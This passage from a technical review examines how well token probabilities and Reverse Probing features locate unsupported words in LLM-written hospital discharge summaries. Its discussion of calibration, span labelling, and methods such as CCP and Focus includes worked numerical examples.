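| "surgery" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact matching gives no credit for a flag on "oxycodone", even though that flag would take a clinician straight to the problem. Partial matching, which Hegselmann and colleagues used to grade GPT-4, gives a flag on the whole sentence the same credit as a flag on the drug. IoU scores the two differently, but it can penalize small differences heavily when spans are short. A flag on "a mild" instead of "mild" has an IoU of only 0.67.

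The labelling rules affect all three measures. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators of mathematical solutions marked the smallest run of text that contained an error, and marked later steps only if they added an independent error. Under these rules, a detector's flags on the consequences of an earlier mistake would count as false alarms.

A token's position within a span also matters, since a scoring model may assign a low probability to only the first piece of a wrong term. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* therefore calculates separate AUROCs for different positions in a span. If all positions were pooled, good results on later tokens could hide a detector's failure to flag the start of an error.

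Experts often disagree about where an error begins and ends, and a single set of final labels hides this. One solution is to use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who marked each character. If five annotators read "mild pneumonia" and all of them mark "mild" but only two mark "pneumonia", the soft labels are 1.0 and 0.4. A majority vote would turn these into 1 and 0.

Mu-SHROOM, a competition at the SemEval-2025 workshop, used both kinds of label to test how well systems find hallucinated spans in several languages. It scored each system on the IoU between its spans and the majority's, and on the correlation between its probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. The organisers reported high disagreement among the annotators. The competition followed *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), in which five annotators judged each output as a whole. *Overview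 of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a later edition for models that process images.

Soft labels would be less informative for Hegselmann's summaries because there were only two annotators, so each label could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A value of 0.5 would also be ambiguous, because one annotator may have disagreed that the text was unsupported, or may have missed an error and agreed it was one later in the discussion.

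### Calibration at the token level

If a dose is marked "40% likely to be unsupported", about 40% of the words with that score should be unsupported. A fair test should check this calibration as well as whether the scores rank unsupported words above supported ones, because a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of only 0.527.

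When errors are rare, calibration measured over all tokens is a poor test of a detector. In the LLM-written summaries, 2.05% of tokens were unsupported, so a detector that gives every token a probability of 2.05% is perfectly calibrated on average but useless. A detector that gives every token a probability of zero has a calibration error of only 0.0205. A better test is to check the high-scoring tokens, for example by counting how many of those with a stated probability above 50% were unsupported.

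Calibration can also fail when the prevalence changes. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on doctor-written summaries and gives a token a probability of 50%. If the same pattern of evidence appears in an LLM-written summary, where errors are rarer, the correct probability is lower:

odds = 1 × (0.0205 / 0.9795) / (0.0733 / 0.9267) = 0.26, so the probability is 0.26 / 1.26 = 21%

This assumes that supported tokens get the same scores in both kinds of summary, and that unsupported tokens do too, which may not be true. So a hospital would have to recheck calibration whenever it changed the writing model.

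A separate detector has an easier task than the LLM. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset of errors in text about images, points out that an LLM would need accurate probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, while a detector needs only one for each token in the text. The usual corrections, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, adjust all scores with the same formula. *SpanCalib-VLM* (2026) argues that this misses differences between tokens. It instead trains a detector to predict the share of annotators who marked each token.

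### Error types and clinical severity

An overall score can hide large differences between types of error. Hegselmann and colleagues report recall for each label, and of two detectors, the one that was weaker overall was better at finding one important type. The table compares these detectors, GPT-4 and the program that flags medical terms missing from the record, on the doctor-written summaries.

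| Unsupported | Medical-term program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Medication | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| Location | 6.9% | 19.0% |
| Time | 2.9% | 24.3% |
| Number | 7.1% | 57.1% |

The program found twice as many of the unsupported conditions, but this may be partly because it flagged about twice as many spans in total. Precision can't be broken down by error type, because a false alarm marks supported text and so has no error type.

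Results for rare types are very uncertain. The generated summaries contain only four unsupported procedures, so if a detector finds two of them, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 7% to 93%.

Each error needs a separate label for severity. Suppose a set of summaries contains eight harmless errors in adjectives and two wrong doses. A detector that misses only the two doses has a recall of 80%, the same as one that misses only two of the adjectives. Clinicians should rate the possible harm of each error before they see the detector's scores, so that the scores can't influence their ratings.

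### Baselines with the same information

A new detector may do better than an old one simply because it has more information. For example, a trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled tokens, while token entropy needs no labels. To test whether a model's internal signals add anything, a researcher can train the same kind of classifier on simple features, such as each word's length, frequency and position, and compare the results.

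Such simple features can help predict which words are hallucinated. In Yeh's biographies, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. The rate was 36.2% for numbers and 11.7% for prepositions and similar words. A classifier given only the position and part of speech of each word would therefore do better than guessing, without measuring uncertainty.

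Access to the record also gives a detector an advantage, so a detector that uses the record should be compared with other methods that use it. These should include simple methods, such as the medical-term program, and a current LLM given the record, the summary and the annotators' instructions. If the detector was trained on labelled summaries, the LLM should also be given some of them as examples, from patients outside the test data.

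## Are raw token probabilities enough?

The simplest word-level score is each token's surprisal or entropy, computed in one pass of a scoring model over the summary. It needs no training or extra samples. These scores are poor at finding wrong words because they measure how predictable a word is, so a correct but unusual word can score higher than a predictable error.

### Uncertain but right, confident but wrong

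*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty a model can have at each word: what kind of claim to make next, which fact to state, and how to word it. Only uncertainty about which fact to state suggests an error. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Text, with the scored token in bold | Reason for the probability | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Backed by the record? |
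|---|---|---|---|---|
| We gave you a **water** pill | "diuretic" would fit as well | 0.20 | 2.3 | yes |
| **During** your stay | a new sentence could begin in many ways | 0.05 | 4.3 | yes |
| Tests found **Sten**otrophomonas | the name of the bacterium is rare | 0.10 | 3.3 | yes |
| Take aspirin **81** mg | 81 mg is the usual low dose in the US, but the record gives 325 mg | 0.80 | 0.3 | no |

A reader who checked every token above 2 bits would check three correct words and skip the wrong dose. Because the dose has the lowest surprisal of the four tokens, any threshold low enough to flag it would flag the other three too. Entropy would also miss the dose. If the remaining probability of 0.2 is all on "325", the entropy is only 0.7 bits. The model might also give "81" a probability of 0.8 if the record did say 81 mg, so the probability alone doesn't show whether the dose comes from the record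 or from patterns in the model's training data.

*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways raw token probabilities can mislead, using one biography of a gymnast. After "Caquatto was born in", the correct year, 1992, had a low probability because the sentence could also have continued with a place. The biography also falsely stated twice that she competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The probability of "2012" was much higher the second time because the model could draw on the first mention. Similarly, if a patient summary wrongly places a pneumonia in the left lung, a second "left" may have a high probability despite being wrong.

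### HalluEntity

Yeh and colleagues tested token scores on HalluEntity, their dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 "entities", units of meaning averaging 1.63 words. These include names and dates, but also "was born" and "on".

The labels come from FActScore, an older dataset of biographies split into short statements, each checked against Wikipedia. For example, if "He was born on March 9, 1941" is true and "He was born in Ramos Mejia" is false, the date counts as correct and the town as hallucinated. Neutral words such as "he" and "in" always count as correct. Of the entities, 15% are hallucinated.

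Yeh and colleagues compared likelihood (their name for surprisal), entropy and three corrected scores: claim-conditioned probability (CCP), Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) and Focus. They averaged the token scores within each entity. The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B as the scoring model. Precision and recall are measured at the threshold with the best F1.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
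|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Likelihood and entropy are barely better than guessing. Likelihood also tends to give more false alarms at the start of a sentence and miss more errors towards the end, where most hallucinations are.

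Using a larger scoring model did not fix the weak performance of raw likelihood. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 across all 17 models, and the smallest model, phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), had the highest. The choice of score mattered more than model size, as the lowest AUROC for Focus was 0.74. All 17 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't rule out an improvement with newer ones.

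None of these models wrote the biographies, and Fadeeva and colleagues argue that scoring with a stand-in model biases the results. In their own experiments, each model scored claims from biographies it had written, but token probability, perplexity and entropy still reached AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.64 in English. Part of the weakness may come from the automatic labels, which agreed with human labels only 77% of the time. On 100 claims with human labels, the same scores reached 0.65 to 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

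Errors are also harder to detect in clinical summaries because they are rarer. In the biographies with fewer than 10% hallucinated entities, every method's best F1 was only about 0.2. At the threshold in the table, Focus wrongly flags about 19% of correct entities. If it had the same recall and false-alarm rate on LLM-written patient summaries, where 2.05% of tokens are unsupported, its precision would fall from 38% to about 7%.

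### Claim-conditioned probability

CCP, the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, tries to keep only the uncertainty about the fact. It takes the ten most probable words at a position and puts each in place of the word in the text. An entailment model then compares each new version with the original:

- If the new version entails the original, the two words count as having the same meaning.
- If it contradicts the original, the words count as different answers to the same question.
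- If it does neither, the new word belongs to another kind of claim, and the method ignores it.

CCP = (probability of words with the same meaning) / (probability of words with the same meaning + probability of words that contradict it)

The token's uncertainty is −log CCP. Function words such as "the" automatically get a CCP of 1, which means no uncertainty.

Suppose a summary says "You broke your collarbone", and the model gives "collarbone" a probability of 0.30, "clavicle" 0.30, "hip" 0.15 and "left" 0.25. "Clavicle" means the same as "collarbone", "hip" contradicts it, and "left" starts by naming the side. CCP leaves out "left", so it is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, and the uncertainty falls from 1.7 bits to 0.3.

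This also splits a word's surprisal into three parts that add up to the total. The table compares "collarbone" with the unsupported "mild" from the first section. The probabilities there were 1/2 for "lung", 1/4 for "pneum", and 1/8 each for "mild" and "severe".

| Word | Kind of claim (bits) | Fact (bits) | Wording (bits) | Total surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collarbone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
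| mild | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

CCP keeps only the "fact" column. For "collarbone", this removes a harmless choice of words. For "mild", it removes two of the three bits, which arise because the model was more likely to give no severity at all. Fadeeva and colleagues ignore uncertainty about whether to include a claim because leaving one out doesn't make a biography less factual. But when a summary adds a detail that the record lacks, the correct alternative is often to leave it out. If the model had given "severe" no probability, the CCP of "mild" would be 1 and the score would not reveal the error.

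CCP improved on raw probability when models scored biographies they had written. Its AUROC was 0.58 to 0.71 for the four English-language models, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the probability of the claim. On the 100 claims with human labels, CCP reached 0.78, while FactScore, a checking tool with access to Wikipedia, reached 0.72. CCP added only 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the step that splits the text into claims.

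On HalluEntity, CCP had a higher AUPRC than likelihood but the same AUROC, so it mainly improved the top of the ranking. For 16 of the 17 scoring models, the CCP threshold with the best F1 flagged every entity, probably because many wrong words scored zero when none of their alternatives contradicted them. A threshold low enough to flag those words also flags every correct word that scored zero.

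### Relevance weighting

Another problem is that words with little meaning can carry much of the uncertainty. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, where the answer to a physics question is "density of an object" and the most uncertain token is "of". When they tested the model OPT-13B on a set of reading questions, tokens with low relevance accounted for most of the total uncertainty.

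The token-level part of SAR is TokenSAR, the method that *Word-Sequence Entropy* adapted for medical answers. It multiplies each token's surprisal by the token's share of the total relevance R (how much the meaning changes without the token):

token score = −log pᵢ · Rᵢ / Σ Rⱼ

This lowers the scores of words like "of", but also of informative words that the rest of the text makes redundant. In a HalluEntity biography that repeatedly mentions the town of Santa Cruz, deleting "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the meaning, so both words get low scores. SAR had the fewest false alarms for most types of words, but also missed the most errors.

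Duan and colleagues designed SAR to score whole answers, and even for that purpose the token weights helped little. Across four chat models and two question sets, token weighting gave an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the plain sum of surprisals and 0.644 for the length-normalised version. Most of the improvement came from a separate step that compares several sampled answers, which raised the average to 0.727 but can't show which word is wrong.

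### Focus

Focus, by Zhang and colleagues, combines several corrections. It scores only keywords, which are nouns and named entities such as people, places and dates. All other tokens get zero. For a keyword at position i, the score is

hᵢ = −log p̂ᵢ + 2^Hᵢ

scoreᵢ = hᵢ + 0.9 · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · scoreⱼ, summed over the earlier keywords

Here p̂ᵢ is a corrected probability, and Hᵢ is the entropy in bits, so 2^Hᵢ is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between. The weights wᵢⱼ measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier keyword when it predicts the current one.

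The second formula deals with errors that get low uncertainty scores because they repeat or follow from earlier errors. One biography wrongly said that a politician joined India's delegation to the United Nations in 1951, then repeated the sentence with 1952. Passing on the uncertainty from earlier keywords raised the second sentence's score from 1.4 to 53.5.

Zhang and colleagues correct token probabilities to keep correct words from looking doubtful. They insert a type label before each name or date, so after "born in" and a date label, "1992" competes mainly with other dates. They also multiply each candidate token's probability by a measure of its rarity and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first token of "Stenotrophomonas" has a probability of 0.1 and a rarity of 10, while its competitors share the remaining 0.9 and each have a rarity of 2. Its corrected probability is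 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.8) = 0.36, and its surprisal falls from 3.3 bits to 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on the GPT-3 articles from *SelfCheckGPT*, where the average surprisal from LLaMA 30B had been little better than random. They started from the average of h over all tokens and added one correction at a time. The AUPRC for finding sentences with any error, on a scale of 100, rose as follows:

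| LLaMA 30B as the scoring model | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Average of h over all tokens | 82.1 |
| + keywords only | 83.0 |
| + uncertainty from earlier keywords | 86.7 |
| + type of name | 88.9 |
| + rarity | 89.8 |

This is the best evidence that a model can usefully score text it did not write. But those labels apply to whole sentences, and 73% of the sentences contained an error.

On HalluEntity, part of Focus's lead probably comes from the labelling rule, since Focus gives most neutral words a score of zero. A rough calculation from the hallucination rates for each part of speech suggests that flagging every noun, name and number, without using probabilities, would give an AUROC of a little over 0.6 for single words. That is higher than likelihood's 0.57 but well below Focus's 0.78.

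The keyword filter also has drawbacks, since Focus missed more errors in verbs and adverbs than likelihood did and flagged many correct names. *Hallu Entity* (2025), the published version of Yeh and colleagues' paper, traces some of these false alarms to lists. A biography can name an actress's films in any order, so each title has a low probability even if it is correct. A list of a patient's medications would have the same problem. Passing on uncertainty can also spread a false alarm from one correct name to the next, and Focus's false alarms did become more common towards the end of sentences.

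In a clinical summary, Focus would skip "mild", "left" and "oral" because they are adjectives. LM-Polygraph's public implementation, *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.focus*, adds numbers to the keywords but not adjectives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their software for recognising names doesn't cover the categories used in specialised fields, so it may also mislabel drugs and procedures.

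Summarisation tests give little reason to expect CCP or Focus to work everywhere. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared whole-text scores on two datasets of news summaries and one of chat summaries. In one set of results, CCP beat plain probability and perplexity on XSum, a news dataset, but not on the other two. Focus tied with perplexity on the chat summaries and did worse than both plain scores on the news summaries.

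### Medical questions with fixed answers

Token probabilities can work well when a model chooses from a short list. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The token probability of the letter predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for the stated confidence. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best threshold, 98% of its answers were correct, compared with 66% below it.

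The advantage was smaller for some models and languages. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The probabilities were also generally too high, with the best thresholds between 91% and 100%.

Data extraction is closer to summarisation because the answer is in the patient's notes. *CeRTS* (Schimmelpfennig, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on extracting clinical features from lung cancer discharge summaries into JSON, a format with named fields. Its method uses all the likely ways to fill in a field and their probabilities, instead of only the model's output. It separated right from wrong answers better than an earlier method for all eight models, and was better calibrated for most. It had trouble with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

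However, a fixed format isn't enough by itself. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked them whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The probability of "A" had an average AUROC of 0.499, no better than guessing, and always fell between 0.323 and 0.337.

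For sepsis, the calibration error was still only 0.07, because the nearly constant probability happened to be fairly close to the true rate of 43%. A conventional classifier trained on the patients' data had a slightly higher error of 0.09.

The exam and diagnosis results probably differ because the tasks do. An exam question usually contains enough information to determine the answer, and the models have read many medical texts that explain such cases. Gao and colleagues asked for a patient's risk, which depends on how often patients with similar measurements have the disease. The models' internal signals did contain useful information. A classifier trained on those signals almost matched the conventional one for sepsis, though the signal-based classifier had the advantage of learning from other patients' diagnoses.

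Checking a summary is more like extraction than risk estimation, because the relevant fact is usually in the record. But in a free-text summary, the model chooses what kind of claim comes next and how to word it as it writes, whereas the prompt for an exam question or JSON field fixes the kind of claim and most of the wording in advance.

Suppose a model gives one dose a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. On a form with a field for the dose, the first has a surprisal of 0.7 bits. In a free summary, the model might have only a 20% chance of mentioning a dose at that point, so the first dose's probability falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and its surprisal rises to 3.1 bits. The extra 2.3 bits come from the choice of topic. This amount varies from word to word, so one word can score higher than another for reasons unrelated to the facts.

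### Summaries of cardiology articles

In *Towards Trustworthy Summarization of Cardiovascular Articles*, Partalidou, Passali and colleagues (2025) had five biomedical models write free-form summaries of 205 research articles on heart and blood vessel disease. They recorded the entropy and the highest token probability at each step, but averaged both over the whole text, so their results can't show whether either measure finds wrong words. Xiao and colleagues do test at the token level, comparing token entropy, as a baseline, with experts' labels for individual tokens.

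Partalidou and colleagues measured accuracy with two automatic tools that compared each summary with the article's abstract, and no human checked the summaries. The tools could therefore count a correct detail from the body of the article as unsupported if the abstract omitted it.

They report four strong correlations, with absolute values between 0.96 and 1.0. Three link uncertainty to accuracy, for two of the five models, and the fourth is between the two uncertainty measures. Each correlation appears to use only four data points, one for each way of running the model. With four points, the p-value equals 1 − |r|, which matches all four reported p-values. If the researchers checked all six pairs of their four measures for each of the five models, they made 30 comparisons, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

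How the software picked words may also have affected entropy. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average entropy fell from 0.99 to 0.16 when the software sampled only from the most probable words instead of always taking the top one. Removing unlikely words from a distribution automatically lowers its entropy, so if the researchers measured entropy after that step, the drop is weak evidence about how certain the model was.

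## How can a model be tested with and without the patient record?

A researcher can test whether a model's prediction depends on the patient record by scoring the same summary twice, once with the record in the prompt and once without it. A word that the record supports should be more probable when the record is in the prompt. Reverse Probing, the method of Xiao and colleagues, trains a classifier on this comparison and other signals from inside the model to find unsupported tokens.

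### Two passes over a finished summary

The method needs a finished summary, its BHC and the experts' labels. It has four steps:

1. Feed the BHC and the summary through an LLM by teacher forcing. The LLM stays frozen, so its weights never change.
2. At each summary token, record the model's prediction, its hidden states and its attention (the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token).
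3. Feed the summary through again without the BHC, and record the new predictions.
4. Turn the measurements for each token into a list of numbers, called features, and train a classifier to predict the experts' label from them.

For a new summary, the classifier gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold determines which tokens to flag. The LLM generates no text and needs only two passes, whatever the summary's length.

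"Reverse" means starting from existing text instead of generating new text. Xiao and colleagues took the idea from models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The LLMs in their study use only the words before it, so when one predicts "mild" in "a mild pneumonia", it hasn't yet reached "pneumonia" in the summary.

In the second pass, without the record, the model still receives the earlier part of the summary, so the comparison measures what the record adds beyond that text.

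### What the record adds to a prediction

The simplest comparison is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a token and the record:

PMIᵢ = log pᵢ − log pᵢ⁻

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i with the record, and pᵢ⁻ is its probability without it. PMI is positive if the record makes the token more probable and negative if it makes the token less probable. Two invented examples, with natural logarithms and each word treated as one token, show the intended pattern:

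- The record lists metoprolol, a heart drug. "Metoprolol" has a probability of 0.40 with the record and 0.02 without it, so its PMI is log 20 = 3.0.
- The record doesn't give the severity of a pneumonia. "Mild" has a probability of 0.15 with the record and 0.14 without it, so its PMI is 0.07.

The comparison can also remove uncertainty about wording. Suppose the model would name the drug only half the time and otherwise write "your heart medicine". If this halves the probability of "metoprolol" in both passes, the PMI is still 3.0, but the surprisal rises.

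Xiao and colleagues also use two adjusted versions. One standardises PMI within each type of medical term, so it compares a drug name with other drug names. The other divides PMI by the token's surprisal, which can produce odd results when a token is almost certain. If "onia" in "pneumonia" has a probability of 0.99 with the record and 0.98 without it, this version gives "onia" about 1.0 and "mild" only 0.04.

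Other features compare the whole prediction instead of one token's probability. The entropy difference is

ΔHᵢ = H(pᵢ) − H(pᵢ⁻)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. A negative value means that the record narrowed the options. Xiao and colleagues describe a token with a difference near zero as "fluent, but not grounded", because the summary's own text was enough to predict it.

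The energy difference uses logits, the raw scores from which an LLM calculates its probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v, the energy and its difference are

E = −log Σ exp(z_v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

ΔE = E − E⁻

Energy keeps information that probabilities lose. In a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 5 and 3, but the energy is −2.1 for the first pair and −5.1 for the second. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Energy* that larger logits can indicate that a model has had enough training on a topic. They tested a related score on questions for which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy can't separate right from wrong answers to these questions, but the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. That score averages the negative logits of the written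 tokens, so these results are only indirect evidence for the version of energy in Reverse Probing.

Energy and PMI are closely related. Because log pᵢ = zᵢ + E, the PMI splits into two parts:

PMIᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ⁻) + ΔE

Unlike ΔE, the first part depends on which token the summary contains. Changing "left" to "right" would leave both ΔE and ΔH at that position unchanged. This is surprising because Xiao and colleagues found ΔE to be the most consistently useful feature. ΔE can show that the record matters at a position, but the classifier needs other features to detect whether the written word fits.

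### Attention and neighbouring words

Each layer of an LLM has several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens the model has read so far. The share of attention on the record is

Aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ, summed over every token j in the record

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to token j when the model is at position i. A value of 0.6 means that 60% of the head's attention is on the record. Other features measure how widely a head spreads its attention and how much this changes from one layer to the next.

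The neighbourhood features average the probabilities of the tokens on each side. Suppose that in "You had a mild pneumonia.", the two tokens before "mild" have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.50, and the two after it have 0.50 and 0.99. Their average is 0.56, well above the probability of "mild" itself, which is only 0.15.

These averages can also help with long medical terms. If a model assigns low confidence to the first token of a wrong diagnosis but very high confidence to the rest, the first token lowers the neighbourhood average of the others. The averages also give the classifier some information about what follows a token, which the LLM doesn't have when it predicts that token.

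### Four groups of features and three classifiers

Xiao and colleagues sort the features into four groups.

| Group | What the features measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | differences between the two passes, and the neighbourhood | PMI, ΔH, ΔE, average probability of nearby tokens |
| Semantic | the prediction with the record | entropy, energy, similarity between the written token and the most probable ones |
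| Internal | the model's computations with the record | hidden states, share of attention on the record |
| Medical knowledge | the kind of word | type of medical term, frequency in the dataset |

The similarity features could help with synonyms, for example when a summary has "clavicle" and the model gives most of its probability to "collarbone".

To see whether more detail helps, the researchers built feature sets of increasing size.

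| Features | Main contents or additions |
|---|---|
| 93 | three comparisons between the passes (probability, entropy and energy), hidden states from 4 layers, 6 attention heads |
| 120 | software that recognises medical terms, a wider neighbourhood, hidden states from 8 layers |
| 204 | PMI and its variants, more comparisons between the passes, changes in attention between layers |
| 454 or 886 | hidden states and changes in attention from all layers |

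The largest set has 454 features for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 886 for models with 70 billion, which have more layers. The paper's itemised lists add up to only 408 and 840. PMI appears only in the sets with 204 features or more. All the hidden-state and attention features come from the pass with the record, so most features in every set don't compare the two passes.

Three kinds of classifier then learn from these features. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. XGBoost and CatBoost build many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can learn combinations, such as "flag a token with a low PMI only if it is a medical term". Logistic regression can't learn such a rule unless someone adds the combination as a separate feature.

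### Where the comparison misleads

PMI measures whether a token depends on the record, which is different from whether the record supports it. The table uses invented probabilities and lists the scored tokens from lowest to highest PMI.

| Text, with the scored token in bold | What the record contains | With record | Without | PMI | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take aspirin **81** mg | aspirin 325 mg | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.12 | no |
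| You **had** a pneumonia | pneumonia | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | yes |
| Please **take** your medications as prescribed | no such advice | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.03 | yes |
| You had a **mild** pneumonia | pneumonia, no severity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.07 | no |
| Take aspirin **81** mg | aspirin 81 mg | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes |
| Keep taking **metoprolol** (second mention) | metoprolol | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | yes |
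| You came in with a **cough** | pneumonia, no cough | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.6 | no |
| Take metoprolol **40** mg | metoprolol 25 mg, simvastatin 40 mg | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.3 | no |
| Keep taking **metoprolol** (first mention) | metoprolol | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.0 | yes |

A rule that flagged every token with a PMI of 0.07 or less would catch the wrong aspirin dose, which surprisal missed, and "mild". But it would also flag "had" and "take", and miss "cough" and the wrong metoprolol dose.

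Words like "had" score near zero because grammar and the preceding words largely determine them. *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling* (2022) compared two language models of the same size, one trained with retrieved documents and one without. The documents improved predictions most for nouns and numbers, then for adjectives and verbs, and much less for words such as prepositions.

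General advice, such as "Please take your medications as prescribed", has a PMI as low as that of an invented detail. It is common in patient summaries, so a model can predict it without reading the record. The annotators accept it, however, because Hegselmann and colleagues let summaries include such advice even if the BHC doesn't mention it. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) reproduces this rule.

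A correct but predictable fact can't have a high PMI. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so PMI is at most −log pᵢ⁻, where pᵢ⁻ is the token's probability without the record. If the model gives "81" a probability of 0.90 without the record, the highest possible PMI is 0.11. The model can also predict the second mention of "metoprolol" without the record by copying the name from earlier in the summary, and it can predict the later pieces of a long drug name from the first ones.

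The record can make some errors more probable. A record about pneumonia raises the probability of "cough" even if the patient never had one. The wrong metoprolol dose is a worse case because "40" is in the record, but as the dose of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. If adding the record raises the probability of the correct "25" from 0.25 to 0.70, its PMI is 1.0, less than half that of the wrong "40", so the comparison makes the error look better supported than the correct dose.

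### What a classifier can and cannot correct

A classifier could learn to ignore many of the false alarms. It could use word frequency, since "had" and "take" are more common than "mild", and probability, since "take" has a probability of 0.60 and "mild" only 0.15. These clues would help less with an unsupported detail in ordinary advice, such as "six weeks" in a sling, because a common duration may be highly probable with or without the record.

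Repeated errors are also difficult to detect. The second mention of a drug can have a high probability in both passes, whether the drug is correct or wrong. The neighbourhood features cover at most seven tokens on either side, so they can't connect the second mention to a first one several sentences earlier.

The share of attention on the record may not help detect the wrong metoprolol dose, because it doesn't show which part of the record the model is using. An attention head that focuses on the simvastatin dose can have the same share as one that focuses on the metoprolol dose. The hidden-state features are also limited, because they reduce each layer's vector to its length, mean and standard deviation, plus measures of change between layers.

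The classifier is most likely to catch the wrong dose when the scoring model gives the correct one a higher probability. In the example, the correct "25" has a probability of 0.70 and the written "40" has 0.20. If the scoring model also confuses the two drugs, this clue disappears. The classifier also has few examples to learn from, because the experts marked only 22 contradicted facts in the 200 summaries.

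### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers compared predictions with and without a source well before Reverse Probing. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) made this comparison for names, dates and numbers in 800 machine-written news summaries. They calculated each item's prior probability using a model without access to the article, and its posterior probability using another model with access. They also recorded whether the item appeared in the article. Using these three features, a classifier gave each item the most common label among the 20 most similar labelled examples.

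The table shows this approach's F1 score out of 100 and how the score changed when the researchers removed one feature at a time.

| Features | Is the item supported by the article? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.9 | 81.8 |
| Without the prior | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| Without the posterior | 91.1 | 70.3 |
| Without the check for appearance in the article | 74.8 | 77.2 |

Looking the item up in the article accounted for most of the performance in judging support, and the prior added less than one point. These results are weak evidence about the wrong-drug problem, because Cao and colleagues excluded the 55 items that came from the article but misrepresented it. In one of their examples, a summary placed a power station in Swansea, which was actually a man's home town.

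van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used PMI while a model was writing. Their software chose words by their probability given the article, but when entropy exceeded a threshold, it also subtracted λ · log p⁻ from each word's score. Here p⁻ comes from a separate language model that doesn't see the article, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalises words that are likely whatever the article says.

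The method lowered the scores of words that began an unsupported span more than those of supported words. For the simpler of two summarisation models, the average drops were 0.55 and 0.35 respectively. The effect on finished summaries was less clear. One automatic measure of factual accuracy rose from 0.155 to 0.167, while another fell from 0.221 to 0.193.

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) used a method closer to the two passes of Reverse Probing. It ran a fixed translation through a model with and without the surrounding text to find which words depended on that text.

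Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used attention from a single pass. For each head, they calculated

lookback ratio = a(source) / (a(source) + a(new text))

where a is the average attention per token. Unlike the share of attention in Reverse Probing, this ratio adjusts for the lengths of the two texts. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a 700-token record and the first 100 tokens of a summary. The share on the record is 0.50, but the lookback ratio is 0.125, because the record's half is spread over seven times as many tokens.

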